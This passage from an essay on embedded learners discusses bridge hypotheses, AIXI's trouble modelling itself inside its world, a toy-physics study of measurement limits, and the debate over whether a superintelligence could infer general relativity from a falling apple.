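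A learner of this kind has to know how its world works and how that world connects to its own inputs. Bensinger (2013), in *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, illustrates this with an imaginary program called Cai that receives colours in groups of four: cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta; then cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow; and so on. Cai starts by assuming that it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid and that the colours show the tiles to its south, west, north and east.

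Two hypotheses fit all the colours Cai has received. In one, black tiles always look cyan, white ones yellow and grey ones magenta, but the tiles change according to rules with several exceptions. In the other, neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, but a grey tile to the north looks cyan instead of magenta. The first has the simpler link between tiles and colours, which Bensinger calls a bridge hypothesis, while the second has the simpler physics. They predict different colours later on, so Cai may eventually be able to rule one out. Until then, its choice depends on how it weighs simple physics against a simple bridge.

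The learner must weigh the simplicity of its world model against the simplicity of the bridge rules that link that model to its experience. If bridges could be arbitrarily complicated, the learner might conclude that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule linking each atom to some elaborate experience. If bridges had to be trivial, it would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped exactly like its own sensations.

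A learner also needs a hypothesis that connects its data to its own hardware. Aristotle thought the brain cooled the blood, and people had to examine other people's brains under microscopes before they could conclude that a mesh of cells did their own thinking. A program that inspected its own computer might find transistors at two voltages, but it would still need a hypothesis about which voltage corresponds to a 1 in its data. Bensinger suggests that a program could also treat a reading of its own memory use as evidence about the machine it runs on, although in a virtual machine the host controls that reading.

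Solomonoff's learner arguably already has a bridge, because a program that predicts a camera's pictures must contain instructions for finding the camera in the simulated world and reading off its pixels. Those instructions make the program longer. Picking out one person among eight billion, for example, takes about 33 bits. I think this bridge is good enough for a learner that only watches, but it fails when what the learner does as a physical object affects what happens to it.

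Soares describes the Heating Up game, in which a box holding ten prizes offers an agent one. The agent can take all ten by cracking the box open, but this requires a very large computation, and a thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. Hutter had extended Solomonoff's learner to an ideal agent called AIXI, which chooses actions as well as predicting. In that formalism, the agent affects the world only through its choices, not through the heat it produces while making them, so it cannot represent the danger.

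Making the ideal learner small enough to fit into the world creates another difficulty. Suppose it considers only programs below a certain length that take at most *t* steps between one input and the next. Running them all takes the learner more than *t* steps, so a program that simulates a world containing the learner must also take more than *t* steps. The learner therefore excludes every such program and, as Soares puts it, "would assign zero probability to its own existence".

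A related problem arises when AIXI's world contains another AIXI agent. AIXI considers only worlds that are computable in a precise sense, a class that does not include AIXI itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concludes that the agent would therefore not have the true world among its hypotheses. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter set out to prove that commonly alleged failures of this kind do occur, using a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with its inputs.

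Soares listed three open questions: which worlds contain a given learner and what "contain" means, how to score the learner's predictions if the world can alter it, and which possible worlds the learner should consider more probable at the start. *Embedded Agency* (2019) stresses that the learner's model has to fit inside the world it models, so it can't be a complete copy. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed a formal theory in 2021, which Kosoy explains in AXRP's *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). The theory describes the world without giving the learner a special place, then works out which computations the world runs, possibly including the learner's own.

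### A subject made of particles

A learner inside its world also has to interact physically with things to measure them. Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026), in *The View from Within*, study this in a toy physics of classical particles that each have a position and a momentum and follow deterministic laws. The learner, which they call a subject, is itself a system of such particles. It learns about an object through an interaction that makes some of its own variables depend on the object's.

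Four factors determine how much it can learn:

- **The laws of physics**, which determine the possible interactions. These are the same throughout the study.
- **The record**, meaning which of the subject's own variables carry its information. It can be none of them, half of them (the positions, for example) or all of them.
- **The initial information**, meaning how much the subject knows in advance about the state of the particles it measures with. Again this can be nothing, half or everything.
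- **The type of learning.** Retrodiction is about the object's state before the interaction and prediction about its state afterwards. A repeatable measurement has to find something that is true both before and after, so that a second measurement would give the same result.

A simple interaction of the kind these laws allow shows where a limit can come from. Let the object have position *q* and momentum *p*, and let the measuring particle have position *Q* and momentum *P*. The interaction changes them as follows:

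*Q* → *Q* + *q*, while *P* stays the same

*p* → *p* − *P*, while *q* stays the same

If the subject knows that *Q* was 0, it knows that the particle's new position equals *q*. But the particle has also changed the object's momentum by an unknown amount *P*. Even if the subject can read its own momentum afterwards, it learns only the size of that change, not the object's momentum before or after it.

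The subject could then use a second particle to measure the object's new momentum, *p* − *P*, and add *P* to get the old one. The second particle would shift the object's position, but the subject could measure that shift too. It would then know the object's position and momentum exactly, both before and after. The measurement still wouldn't be repeatable, because the object has changed and the same procedure would give different numbers. If the subject had known in advance that *Q* and *P* were both 0, there would have been no kick and the problem would not have arisen.

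Gonda and colleagues worked out every combination. A subject without a record learns nothing, and the other cases come out like this:

| Type of learning | Record | Nothing known in advance | Half known | Everything known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrodiction | Half | Half | Half | All |
| Retrodiction | All | All | All | All |
| Prediction | Half | Nothing | Half | All |
| Prediction | All | Nothing | All | All |
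| Repeatable | Half | Nothing | Half | All |
| Repeatable | All | Nothing | Half | All |

"Half" in the last three columns means that the subject can learn at most half of the object's variables, and only compatible ones, such as all the positions. With partial initial information, this limit applies to repeatable measurements even if the subject has a complete record of its own state. The limit disappears if the subject fully knows the initial state of its measuring particles. But no process in the toy physics can make an initial state more definite, so that knowledge needs another source. Gonda and colleagues suggest that thermodynamics might justify assuming it, for example through an orderly beginning of the universe.

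Prediction is harder than retrodiction because it requires the same information to end up in both the object and the record, while retrodiction requires it only in the record. To retrodict, the subject can swap states with the object, so that its own particles hold the object's old state exactly and the object takes on theirs. If the subject didn't know its particles' state before the swap, it now knows everything about the object's old state and nothing about its present one. The experimenters with Moore's machine were in the opposite position, knowing the present state but not the earlier one, because the machine's rules send different states to the same successor, which reversible laws never do.

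These limits assume that the subject knows the laws, the interaction and the possible initial states without having to store any of this in its record. A subject that records only half of its variables can learn everything about an object half its size if it has complete initial information, but the same record would be too small to hold the state of a larger object or of the subject itself.

For some subjects, the limits match those of Robert Spekkens's earlier toy theory, which reproduces some features of quantum mechanics. Gonda and colleagues say that extending their analysis to full quantum theory is not straightforward. The limits would be the same whether or not a computer ran the toy world.

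### General relativity from a falling apple

People also disagree about how much an ideal learner could infer from very little data. In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines an Earth where people are much cleverer than we are. One night stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, always by a factor of exactly 256. After a month and a half, people have received 4,194,304 bits, which they arrange in a grid. Their leading theory is that the grid shows objects in a world with five spatial dimensions. Another grid arrives every ten years, and people gradually infer the physics of that world. They become reasonably certain that their own universe is a simulation on a computer there.

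Yudkowsky argues that even these people come nowhere near the theoretical limit. Each additional bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, so 20 bits could in principle single out one of a million equally likely hypotheses. He says a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be directly considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps as less likely than Newton's theory.

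titotal (2023), in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, argues that this is wrong or at least misleading. titotal, a computational physicist, points out that a 400-megapixel photograph taken in a dark room with the lens cap on contains hardly any information about the room. Similarly, once a few frames have shown that the apple accelerates steadily, further frames add very little.

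In Newton's theory, masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side show no sign of it. If each weighs 0.1 kilograms and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is under 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds it would move each apple by about a billionth of a metre. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because it was calculated using the force as the acceleration.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball and a delicate balance shielded from moving air.

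The downward acceleration has simpler explanations than the mutual attraction of masses. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or the camera might be in a spaceship that is speeding up. To explain it by attraction, the learner has to suppose an object outside the picture about 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple. The learner also could not tell that the force weakens with the square of the distance, because gravity changes by only about one part in three million over a one-metre drop near the ground.

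The disagreement is partly about what Yudkowsky claimed. Solomonoff's learner gives every computable theory some weight before the first frame arrives. If "under consideration" means having some weight, the claim is true regardless of what the apple does. titotal takes it to mean that the learner would assign the theory a fairly high probability, and on that reading I think titotal is right. Near the Earth's surface, Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by about one part in a billion at most, far less than a webcam can detect. The frames therefore don't change the prior odds between the two theories, and with so little data those odds depend heavily on the choice of language.

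A defender of Yudkowsky could reply that the pictures show more than motion, since perhaps objects like apples and grass can exist only under certain laws. titotal answers that a simulated apple can exist under any laws a programmer likes, and that a programmer who needs only a falling apple has no reason to include general relativity. The two pictures in titotal's essay, one of an apple and one of grass, came from computer graphics programs that contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. A learner that inferred general relativity from them would have been right about the programmers' world but wrong about the programs that produced its inputs.
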